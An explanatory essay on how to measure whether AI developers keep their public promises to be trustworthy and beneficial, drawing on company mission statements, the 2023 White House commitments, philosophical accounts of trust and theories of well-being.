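# Measuring AI developers' promises to be trustworthy and beneficial

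## What AI developers promise, and how the promises differ

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence publish statements about what they are trying to achieve and how they will behave. Three leading developers, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have each said publicly that they work for the benefit of humanity. In 2023, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also pledged to earn the public's trust. A stated goal is an aim that a developer sets itself in public, and it may or may not be binding. Judging whether a company has kept its word requires starting from the exact wording, because some of these statements are easy to break and others are almost impossible to break.

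The developers' goals sound alike when stated briefly. Google DeepMind aims to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and OpenAI aims "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic exists to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Lévesque (2026) calls such aspirations "remarkably similar" in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of the companies' legal structures.

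The promises are similar at a high level, but Google DeepMind's is about how and why it builds AI, while OpenAI's is about how AGI turns out for everybody, whoever builds it. OpenAI says in its Charter that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others reach the same outcome. Anthropic's promise includes a time horizon, so good results this year would not show whether the company had succeeded.

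On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced more detailed promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Nine more companies signed over the following year. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups eight commitments under three principles. Safety is a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, which includes letting outsiders test them. Security is a duty to guard models against hackers and disloyal insiders. Trust is a duty to "do right by the public and earn the people's trust", and covers labels for AI-generated pictures and sound, public reports on models' capabilities and limits, research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

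### Four kinds of promise

AI developers make four kinds of promises, which differ in what it would take to break them: missions, principles, specific commitments, and safety frameworks with thresholds.

A company's mission is the purpose for which it says it exists. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits "all of humanity". Read literally, the mission would fail if AGI left even one person no better off, which nobody at the company can have meant. If it means that humanity benefits overall, OpenAI fails only if AGI is bad for the world on balance, and by then it may be too late to hold anyone to the promise. The mission also has no deadline. A critic may be right that one of OpenAI's decisions works against the mission, but will struggle to name an event that everyone would have to accept as a breach.

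Principles are rules for weighing decisions. The first of the AI principles that Google published in 2018 is "Be socially beneficial", and Google said it would go ahead with a project where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". Google would break this principle by launching a project without believing the benefits were that large, or without weighing them against the risks. The evidence of a breach would be in internal memos and in what people at Google thought. A harmful product would not prove a breach, since Google could have weighed the benefits and risks honestly and been wrong.

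A specific commitment names an act that a company will perform. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden called the 2023 commitments "concrete", and the sixth is more concrete than most. Under it, companies promise to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model, covering the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave). Releasing such a model without a report breaks the commitment, and anyone can easily check online whether a company has done so. The July 2023 text applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose models trailed the frontier did not have to publish reports on them. By September the White House had changed the comparison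 to each company's own best previous model, which closed that gap for later signatories. Companies could still decide which releases counted as "significant".

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. The promise is therefore conditional on what the model can do. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, that version paired levels of capability with the protections each level would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic would have broken this commitment by continuing past a threshold with the protections unfinished. A less obvious failure would be testing too weakly to notice that a model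 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes how the pause commitment disappeared. Anyone judging the company's more recent conduct has to use later text, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and has sections on published risk reports and external review.

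The sorting works better on sentences than on whole documents. OpenAI's Charter is mostly mission and principle, but in it OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. This is a conditional promise with a rough threshold, typically a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the Charter contains no procedure for deciding which rivals are value-aligned. In the White House list, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is a principle listed as a commitment.

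### From a word to a measurement

Checking whether a company has kept any of these promises requires measurement, and the vocabulary for that comes from the social sciences. A school's quality, for example, is a construct, meaning an abstract quality that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from signs. An operationalisation is the choice of observable things to stand for the construct, as when an education ministry decides to judge school quality by exam results. The ministry then needs at least one indicator, an observable item that it scores by a stated rule, such as the share of sixteen-year-olds who pass the national mathematics exam.

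Two inspectors go through the same records and get pass rates of 71% and 84%, because the first counted pupils who missed the exam as failures and the second left them out. The measure has poor reliability, which is how far repeated or independent scorings of the same thing agree. The ministry can fix that by tightening the rule. But even if both inspectors get 71% every time, the measure may still have poor validity, which is how far it captures the construct it is named after. A school in a rich district may have a high pass rate because the parents pay for tutors. Another may raise its rate by persuading weak pupils to leave the year before. Both figures would be reliable, but they would mislead a parent who read them as measures of teaching.

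Trustworthiness (deserving trust, not merely being trusted) and benefit to humanity are both constructs, like school quality. Developers have begun to break them into parts. Anthropic divides the public benefit in its charter into five "pillars", two of which are that the technical problems of AI safety are solved and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. This begins to make public benefit measurable, but each pillar is still a construct that needs its own indicators.

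The same is true of some of the promises that sound specific. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to score the signatories but found no "decidable criteria" in the text, so they had to turn the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children. A "yes" required public documentation from the company itself. Two scorers could well agree on whether such a document exists, which would make the indicator reliable. It is harder to establish the indicator's validity, which depends on how much the document reveals about the protection of children.

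### How the wording has moved

A company can get out of a promise by rewriting it, so anyone judging whether it kept its promises also needs to know which version applied when. OpenAI's record is unusually easy to follow because it began as a charity and had to describe its purpose to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. In its 2016 application for tax-exempt status, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and added that it would not be constrained by a need to earn a financial return.

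The application also contained plainer statements, reported in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit firms, and intended to make its research freely available. Outsiders can check these statements far more easily than the goal, and OpenAI has since developed commercial products and entered joint ventures. But OpenAI had presented the statements as plans, and Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw nothing improper in a structure that developed later, provided the organisation reported it, as OpenAI did. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI's mission had stayed constant while its way of pursuing it had evolved.

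A charity must also describe its mission on its annual tax return, and the tax authority can use it to judge whether the charity still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Return for | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Same goal as in the application, plus helping the world build safe AI, spreading its benefits widely and evenly, and sharing plans openly |
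| 2018 | No more mention of sharing plans or of a larger community |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | "Most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits"; OpenAI will now build and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | "Benefits humanity" becomes "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely" only in its tax returns for 2022 and 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* in November 2024, and signed a return with a shortened statement that omits the word on 17 November 2025. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. This is an understandable mistake, because every return up to 2023 contained the phrase "safe AI technology".

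Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the change, argued that it signalled a higher priority for profit than for safety. Without an explicit mention of safety in the mission, he wrote, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". OpenAI replied that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The current mission sentence was already in the 2018 Charter, alongside a separate section on long-term safety. It was also in the company's articles of incorporation, as opponents of its restructuring pointed out in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The accomplishments section of OpenAI's 2024 tax return still referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". On this evidence, the deletion brought the tax form into line with older documents and is only a weak sign that OpenAI's priorities changed.

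The other deletions in the 2024 return arguably matter more than the deletion of "safely", which never came with a test. "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was a claim about the company's present condition that an accountant could have tested. For spreading benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, one could at least count who gets access and on what terms. The kind of promise has also changed. In 2016 OpenAI promised to choose the way most likely to do good, so critics could fault it for passing over a better option even if all ended well. Now it promises to "ensure" a result, which is bolder but harder to fault until the result is known.

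OpenAI has kept the one-sentence mission since then and added new principles around it. The five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under adaptability, OpenAI reserves the right to change the other four and promises to be open about "when, how, and why" it does so. That promise is specific enough that a silent edit would break it. Anthropic's legal purpose has changed less. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 certificate of incorporation referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit.

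Google's revision of its 2018 principles is the clearest case of a company removing the part of a document that outsiders could check. The principles followed months of protest over Project Maven, for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract and dozens resigned. Google responded with seven objectives and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google called the principles "concrete standards", which was fair at least for weapons, because a contract to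 build one would have been a breach whatever Google believed about the benefits.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced all this with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. *Responsible AI*, Google's announcement of the change, said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI and work with companies to support national security. The revised text, *Our AI Principles*, omits the list of excluded applications. It keeps the weighing of benefits against foreseeable risks, and a promise of oversight and due diligence to align with international law and human rights. The weighing clause is now a little stricter on paper, because Google dropped the words "we believe" from it. But someone who objects to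 a weapons project can no longer simply point to the project. They have to show that Google misjudged the benefits or that its due diligence was poor. *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025), from Senator Markey's office, described the removal of the list as "seemingly reversing a key promise".

### Three questions for any promise

Readers can ask three questions about each of these statements. The first is what the words mean. The White House text refers to companies earning trust, for example, but a company might do that through good advertising without deserving it. The second is whether anyone can measure what was promised, and whether they can do so from outside the company. The public can see that a report is missing, but a badly weighed decision is visible mainly to the people who made it. The third is whether breaking the promise has consequences. The 2023 commitments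 contain no penalty, and the White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Lévesque thinks that the leading companies, whatever their legal form, end up settling conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If she is right, companies will keep a promise that has no penalty roughly until it conflicts with making money.

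## Deciding what "trustworthy" means

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments pledged to earn the public's trust but did not say what would count as earning it. Trust is an attitude people have towards a company, while trustworthiness is a property of the company itself. Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness consists of, and an investigator would need different evidence to test for it under each account.

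### Good will and self-interest

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. People rely on something when they count on it to behave as expected, without supposing that it owes them anything. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will. People who trust someone accept that he could harm them and expect that he will not, which is why he can let them down or even betray them.

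Good will is hard to observe in a business. Baier describes a shopkeeper whose customers rely on his concern for profit to make him guard the food against poisoners. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't reduce his profits. Both motives usually lead to the same behaviour. To find good will in an AI developer, an investigator would need to find decisions where safety cost the company money and no outsider would have noticed a different choice, such as delaying a launch over a fault that only its staff knew about. Few such decisions become public, and the company chooses which ones do.

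Good will is also not enough. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better is untrustworthy, even if he means well, because the parents entrusted him only with their child. A developer that sincerely wants to benefit all of humanity could make the same mistake by making decisions that nobody entrusted to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adds that good will may not be necessary either, since people trust strangers without presuming any. Baier later wrote that her account could not easily cover organisations, as Katherine Hawley reports in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017).

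The political scientist Russell Hardin's account of trust fits businesses more easily. In his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, he says we often trust people who have their own reasons for looking after us: "You value the continuation of our relationship". Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. To apply it to a developer, an investigator would ask how much of its revenue comes from customers who could leave, how easily they could switch to a rival, and whether past failures lost it business. The investigator could learn much of this from company accounts and contracts, without having to know the chief executive's private motives.

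The account's weakness is that it covers only people the company wants to keep. An illustrator whose drawings went into the training data may have no relationship with the developer that it would mind losing. Even customers may get only partial protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves enough of their interests to keep them, but ignores one because they can't see that he is ignoring it. A developer could likewise look after speed and price, which customers notice, but be careless about how long it stores their conversations.

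Hardin did not think that every strong incentive creates trust. The chapter *Trust, Distrust, and Power* reports his argument that trust does not apply when I am holding a gun to your head, although I know you will do as I tell you. Similarly, if a developer behaves well only because an inspector is in the building, the public has reason to rely on it but not to trust it. Margaret Urban Walker is less strict and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks a trustworthy person may be motivated by fear of penalties, as long as they act as they should. Outside enforcement could therefore help make a company trustworthy on Walker's view, but on Baier's it could only make the company safer to rely on.

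### Honesty, competence and reliability

Someone with a developer to judge by the end of the month may prefer Onora O'Neill's approach, which requires no theory of motives. O'Neill, a philosopher who has also sat on Britain's Banking Standards Board, sets out three standards for judging people and institutions in a briefing on corporations, O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017). They are honesty in the claims and commitments that someone makes, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability in being both honest and competent. (Reliability here means steadiness of conduct, and not agreement between scorers.)

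An investigator could test a developer's honesty by comparing what it published about a model with what its own staff had found, and its competence by checking whether its safety tests catch the faults that outsiders later discover. Testing reliability requires the same comparisons over many releases, including the embarrassing ones. The standards also separate failures that need different remedies. Hiding a dangerous test result is dishonest, but a company that never found the danger may just be bad at testing.

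O'Neill ties judgements of trustworthiness to "specific, relevant matters". A developer might be honest about its models' coding ability but evasive about where it got its training data, and a single overall verdict would hide the difference. She also doubts that publishing more documents is enough, because readers often cannot find, understand or assess them. A 200-page technical report could satisfy a promise of transparency without helping a hospital manager decide whether to buy the model.

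### Keeping promises and making fewer of them

Hawley's account fits the study of company promises more directly than the other main accounts. In the chapter *Trustworthiness*, from a 2019 book, Hawley treats trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. This takes caution in making commitments and diligence in keeping them, whatever the motive for keeping them. People can therefore be untrustworthy without being dishonest. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes the "terribly nice person" who cannot refuse a request and so misses deadlines, and the overconfident person who promises what he lacks the skill to deliver. A laboratory that sincerely promises to control systems it does not yet understand would be untrustworthy in the same way as the overconfident person if it turned out to be unable to control them.

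To apply the account, an investigator would list the developer's commitments, with the date and outcome of each. The list would exclude hopes that the developer never committed to fulfilling. If I count on a colleague to remind me about a meeting and she does not, Hawley thinks the fault is mine, because she never undertook to do it. *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?* (Kirby, Kirton and Crean, 2018) applies Hawley's view to companies and distinguishes a commitment from an aspiration, an aim or a prediction. A commitment overrides later reasons to act differently, such as profit, and the party to whom the company owes it may demand a remedy. Most mission statements would not count as commitments on this test, and OpenAI's 2016 statement that it had no plans to develop commercial products might not either.

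Suppose Firm A makes ten promises and keeps eight, while Firm B makes two and keeps both. If trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, B is more trustworthy, because it has none and A has two. But A has kept four times as many promises. A third firm that promised nothing would also have no unfulfilled commitments, although its percentage of promises kept would be undefined.

B's perfect record is weak evidence about what B will do next. A firm with an 80% chance of keeping any given promise would keep two out of two 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so a firm no better than A would often have a record like B's. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. The estimated chance of keeping the next promise is then (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) for A and (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) for B, both of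 which equal 75%. This calculation assumes that all the promises are equally difficult, but a firm that makes only two has probably picked easy ones.

Hawley argues that promising less can make a firm more trustworthy, but that this is not always a good way to behave. The account is a "negative" one, on which people can be trustworthy while avoiding commitments as far as possible. But Hawley also describes an opposing "clean-hands" vice of over-caution, in people who offer only to try to meet a deadline and never volunteer information for fear of getting it wrong. According to the University of St Andrews' notice of the book, *How to be Trustworthy* (2019), too many commitments can make us untrustworthy, and too few can make us bad friends, colleagues or citizens. So a developer that replaces "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing" makes its promise easier to keep, but gives everyone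 else less to rely on when they plan.

There are also limits to how far a firm can cut its promises. Hawley points out that people take on "meta-commitments", commitments to make further commitments later, and that trustworthiness can then require new promises. Anthropic made one in the first version of its safety framework, promising to define tests for its fourth level of danger before it first trained a model at the third. Companies also acquire implicit commitments. Kirby and colleagues argue that Facebook took on a commitment to protect its users' privacy by inviting them to store their data with it, whatever it had promised. Suppose that A's ten promises include eight that B never wrote down but that B's customers could legitimately expect of it. If B fails to meet three of those eight, it has really kept seven commitments out of ten, which is a worse record than A's. It is hard to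 decide which unwritten commitments exist. Kirby and colleagues would exclude any that the company gave no sign of accepting and could not have been expected to notice and disclaim.

Rewriting a promise after people have relied on it is different from never making it. According to Kirby and colleagues, only the party owed a commitment can release a company from it. If Google's 2018 list of excluded applications was a commitment to the public, rather than just a statement of current policy, Google could not free itself by deleting the list.

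The commitment account also has gaps. Kirton describes an enlisted sailor in the water after his ship sank, a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The sailor trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up the officers first, because the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats, and he felt betrayed when the rescuers followed that duty. A developer could similarly keep every promise to its investors and let down the public. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, objects that existing theories do not specify what trustworthiness requires when the trusted party has discretion. Google's promise to weigh benefits against risks leaves it this kind of discretion.

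Kirby and colleagues think that companies have no general moral duty to be trustworthy, because customers in a fair market can choose between more and less trustworthy suppliers. They think the duty arises where a company has market power, political power or the ability to intimidate, where people have no choice, or where its conduct could damage trust in a whole system. Leading AI developers plausibly meet some of these conditions. For example, when a government buys a model and uses it to process benefits claims, claimants cannot choose a different supplier.

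### The system, the company and the arrangements around them

People use the word "trustworthy" for an AI system, for the company that makes it, and for the arrangements around both, such as laws, inspectors and technical standards. One of these can be trustworthy when another is not. A lift may be safe even if its manufacturer has a record of lying, provided an inspector tests every lift and can shut it down. An honest developer may sell a model that invents legal citations. A good test result for a model is therefore not evidence that its developer keeps promises.

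Some philosophers deny that an AI system can be trustworthy at all. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can only rely on such a system. Ryan sorts accounts of trust into rational, affective and normative ones. On a rational account, trusting something means predicting that it will do as expected. An AI system can meet that standard, but Ryan regards this as reliance, not trust. Affective accounts, like Baier's, require good will, and a machine has no feelings towards anybody. Normative accounts require someone who can be held responsible for their actions, which a machine can't be. Ryan also worries that calling the machine trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

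Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Union's expert group on AI, criticized the group's own theme of trustworthy AI in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He called the idea "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and described it as a marketing story invented by industry. He pointed out that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy company or government behave worse.

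One reply is that this dispute is mostly about a word. Hawley notes that people often talk of trusting inanimate objects, and that some philosophers distinguish "predictive" from "normative" trust. Hawley thinks many public worries about trustworthiness are worries about reliability, but are still pressing. For example, a patient wants to know how often a diagnostic system misses a tumour, whether the hospital calls the system "trustworthy" or "reliable".

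We can also read "trustworthy AI" as a claim about people. The expert group wrote that trustworthiness covers everyone and every process involved in a system's life, not only the system. Hawley's comparison with instruments supports this interpretation. A complex machine asserts nothing when it gives a reading, but we can hold its designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy. This deals with Ryan's worry about responsibility only if somebody names those people, which a label on the product does not do.

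The most ambitious reply is that some machines might meet a demanding account of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the philosopher Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy person treats someone's reliance on them as a compelling reason to act, and may do so from any of several motives. A software agent that took more care once it learned that a clinic depended on its work would at least appear to do this. Ryan could answer that finding a reason compelling involves more than changing one's behaviour, and testing the agent's behaviour would not settle the disagreement. For someone judging a developer, the safer course is to report how reliable the system is and to keep the word "trustworthy" for whoever can be held accountable for it.

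A company may not qualify either. Hawley suspected that, for groups, "reliability is all that we need". When a company issues a misleading report, we can resent the individuals who produced it, even without knowing who they are, and demand better reports, without supposing that the company itself betrayed anyone. Hawley called this answer tentative, and conceded that a group formed to deceive the public seems untrustworthy, not merely unreliable. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) defends trust in groups against Hawley's view. A company does differ from a machine in a relevant way, because it can make a contract, apologise and pay compensation. An investigator can keep the same register of promises on either view, but if Hawley is right, there is a reason to record the individuals who made or broke each one.

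### Two official lists

Governments have mostly listed what makes AI trustworthy rather than addressing the philosophy. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, lists seven requirements. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, describes seven characteristics. Both are voluntary.

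| EU expert group, 2019 | Closest NIST characteristics, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
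| Human agency and oversight | No separate item |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item |

NIST divides technical performance more finely. The European group's list covers more of what surrounds the system, including human control over it and its effects on society and the environment. A model that worked perfectly but strained the local power supply could therefore do well on NIST's items. Neither list has an item for whether the developer keeps its promises, so a company could break several promises and still sell a system that satisfied most of both lists.

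The items can also conflict. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups needs records of real conversations. Sharing those records would improve transparency, but keeping them confidential or deleting them would better protect users' privacy. Protecting privacy can also make fairness harder to check, because a company that never records its users' ethnicity will struggle to find out whether its system treats ethnic groups differently.

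Suppose scorers rate two systems out of ten. System X gets 9 for privacy and 4 for transparency, while system Y gets 5 and 9. With equal weights, Y wins by 7 to 6.5. If privacy counts for 70% of the total, X wins by 7.5 to 6.2. The order flips once privacy's share passes five ninths, or about 56%, and no fact about either system can determine whether the share should be above or below that.

Neither document supplies the weights. The European group called its requirements equally important, but told developers to settle conflicts between them in context, and to explain and document their choices. It said developers who could find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics and also leaves trade-offs to the people involved. It adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as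 its weakest characteristic. Using that as a scoring rule would mean comparing each system's lowest mark, and Y would win by 5 to 4 regardless of the weight given to privacy.

Leaving the weights open makes sense because a tumour detector and a film recommender should have different weights, but it also lets a developer choose its weights after seeing its results. Anyone who uses the lists to judge a company should fix the weights beforehand and publish them, or report the items separately.

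### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The EU brought the language of trustworthy AI into law with its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and providers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object to this approach in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, first published in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. They argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, and that it adopted a simplistic idea of trust and overstated how much regulation could do to promote trust.

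The law treats a system's risk as either acceptable or not, while trust and trustworthiness come in degrees. Acceptability and trust also depend on different people's judgement. An engineer may reasonably find a 2% error rate acceptable in software that flags benefit fraud. But a claimant it wrongly accuses may still have no good reason to trust the office that uses it if nobody there will explain the decision or hear her appeal. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed research on trust and AI in the public sector and concluded that it was uncertain whether the EU could produce trust among citizens. They warned that people might trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserved.

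In the Act's defence, a regulator needs a standard that a company can fail, and "acceptable risk" is easier to turn into one than good will or honesty. The objection is strongest against the word "trustworthy", because a system that meets the legal standard has passed a test of safety and process, which isn't enough to show that it is trustworthy.

### Why surveys of public trust measure something else

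Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI companies measure public attitudes. Suppose that 40% of people say in January that they trust a developer, and 55% say so in June, after it has run a television campaign and changed nothing else. If a second pollster gets the same figures, the measure is reliable. But it has poor validity as a measure of trustworthiness, because the company is no more honest or competent than it was in January.

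O'Neill gives the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who took billions of dollars from hundreds of people and got away with it for almost two decades. A survey of his clients during that time would presumably have found plenty of trust. O'Neill concludes that the aim should be well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, and in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she calls the aim of having more trust misconceived. Companies still find that aim attractive. James Bardrick, then head of Citi in the UK, wrote in the briefing he shared with O'Neill that the bank's ultimate goal was "a set of desired reputations" with its key stakeholders.

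People also form these attitudes without checking much. According to an article in ProMarket, the public came to accept automatic lifts simply because people saw others using them safely. Relying on what others do can work well for a technology whose failures are quick and visible, but less well for an AI system that leaks data without anyone noticing or gives slightly worse advice to some people than to others. The trend in public trust is also open to dispute. In 2017, O'Neill found little change in the polls, while in 2018, Kirby and colleagues cited a well-known survey that showed trust in corporations at a record low.

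Surveys are more useful when the people answering have seen the conduct in question. *Commitments, Disrupted*, a paper from Harvard's ethics centre, describes a survey that asks employees how well their company keeps its commitments. The researchers piloted it, along with a scorecard, in an 18-month study of a large multinational firm. Employees know about missed deadlines and ignored warnings that never reach the public. But employees of an AI developer may own shares in it or fear for their jobs, so an investigator would want their answers to be anonymous and would check them against documents.

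## Deciding what "beneficial" means

A developer could keep every promise it made without benefiting anyone, so evaluators need a separate standard for benefit. Whether a developer "benefits all of humanity" can depend on five choices the evaluator makes: what counts as a benefit, who has to receive it, how to combine one person's gain with another's loss, what to compare the outcome with, and how long to wait before judging.

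Developers have described some of what they count as benefits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names higher living standards across the world, deeper human knowledge and lower barriers to innovation. Outside guidance is limited. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), which compares ethics guidelines with developers' published documentation of their models, notes that the guidelines rarely discuss how developers ensure a positive effect on society's well-being.

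### Pleasure, preferences and objective goods

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* explains that most of them sort theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Derek Parfit made this division standard in 1984, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

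Hedonists think that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If a lonely man talks every evening to a companion chatbot, enjoys it, and believes the chatbot is fond of him, a hedonist would count the evenings as good for him unless they crowd out something he would enjoy more. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. A desire theorist would say the lonely man isn't getting what he wants if he wants real affection, and an objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good would say he lacks a friend. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from friendship when they value it for its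 own sake, so hedonism can explain why the machine repels us.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that some people got a warm version that sought a relationship and others got a cold, formal one. At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. The warm versions also lifted mood slightly, though this effect faded over the month. People who had used them became more inclined to seek AI companionship, yet the researchers found no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while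 liking it less. A hedonist would therefore see a small and shrinking benefit, while a company that took returning users as proof of benefit would see a growing one.

Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Economists took to this idea because they can observe choices, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. AI companies can also observe choices more easily than pleasure, since their usage data shows who comes back. Parfit objects by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which the user can always satisfy for free. If well-being were just the sum of satisfied desires, starting to take the drug would improve the user's life.

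A feed of AI-generated videos could work in much the same way. Suppose a student opens it eighty times a day and gets a clip she wants each time, but wishes she weren't someone who did this. Many desire theorists would give that wish more weight than her desire for each clip, because they prioritize desires about one's life as a whole, or the desires one would have if fully informed. A hedonist would want to know how she felt while watching. *Life satisfaction theories* argues that the life satisfaction view, which is popular with social scientists, is really a desire theory about one's life as a whole. If so, asking her how satisfied she is with her life would not be a neutral way to settle the matter.

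According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are common candidates. An AI tutor might refuse to write a pupil's essay and make her work through the argument, even though she is bored and only wants the essay. If she learns something, an objective list theorist counts the learning itself as a benefit. A hedonist would count it only if it later brought her pleasure, and a desire theorist would ask what she would want if she knew more.

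Critics usually complain that such lists are elitist, and the complaint has some force when a few companies could be writing the list for pupils everywhere. A defender can add autonomy to the list, or adopt a hybrid theory on which knowledge benefits the pupil only if she enjoys or wants it. Thinking that something is good for her also doesn't commit anyone to forcing it on her.

Developers' language fits several theories of well-being. Google DeepMind's list includes deeper human knowledge, which is a benefit in itself only on an objective list theory. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, discusses AI for "human flourishing", a term that suits Aristotelian versions of the same theory. Usage figures suit a desire theory.

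For many products, the choice between theories of well-being makes no difference. A drug that cures a painful disease reduces suffering, gives patients what they want and restores their health. A measurer can start with cases like that and, where the theories disagree, report the result under each one separately.

### Machines that achieve our objectives

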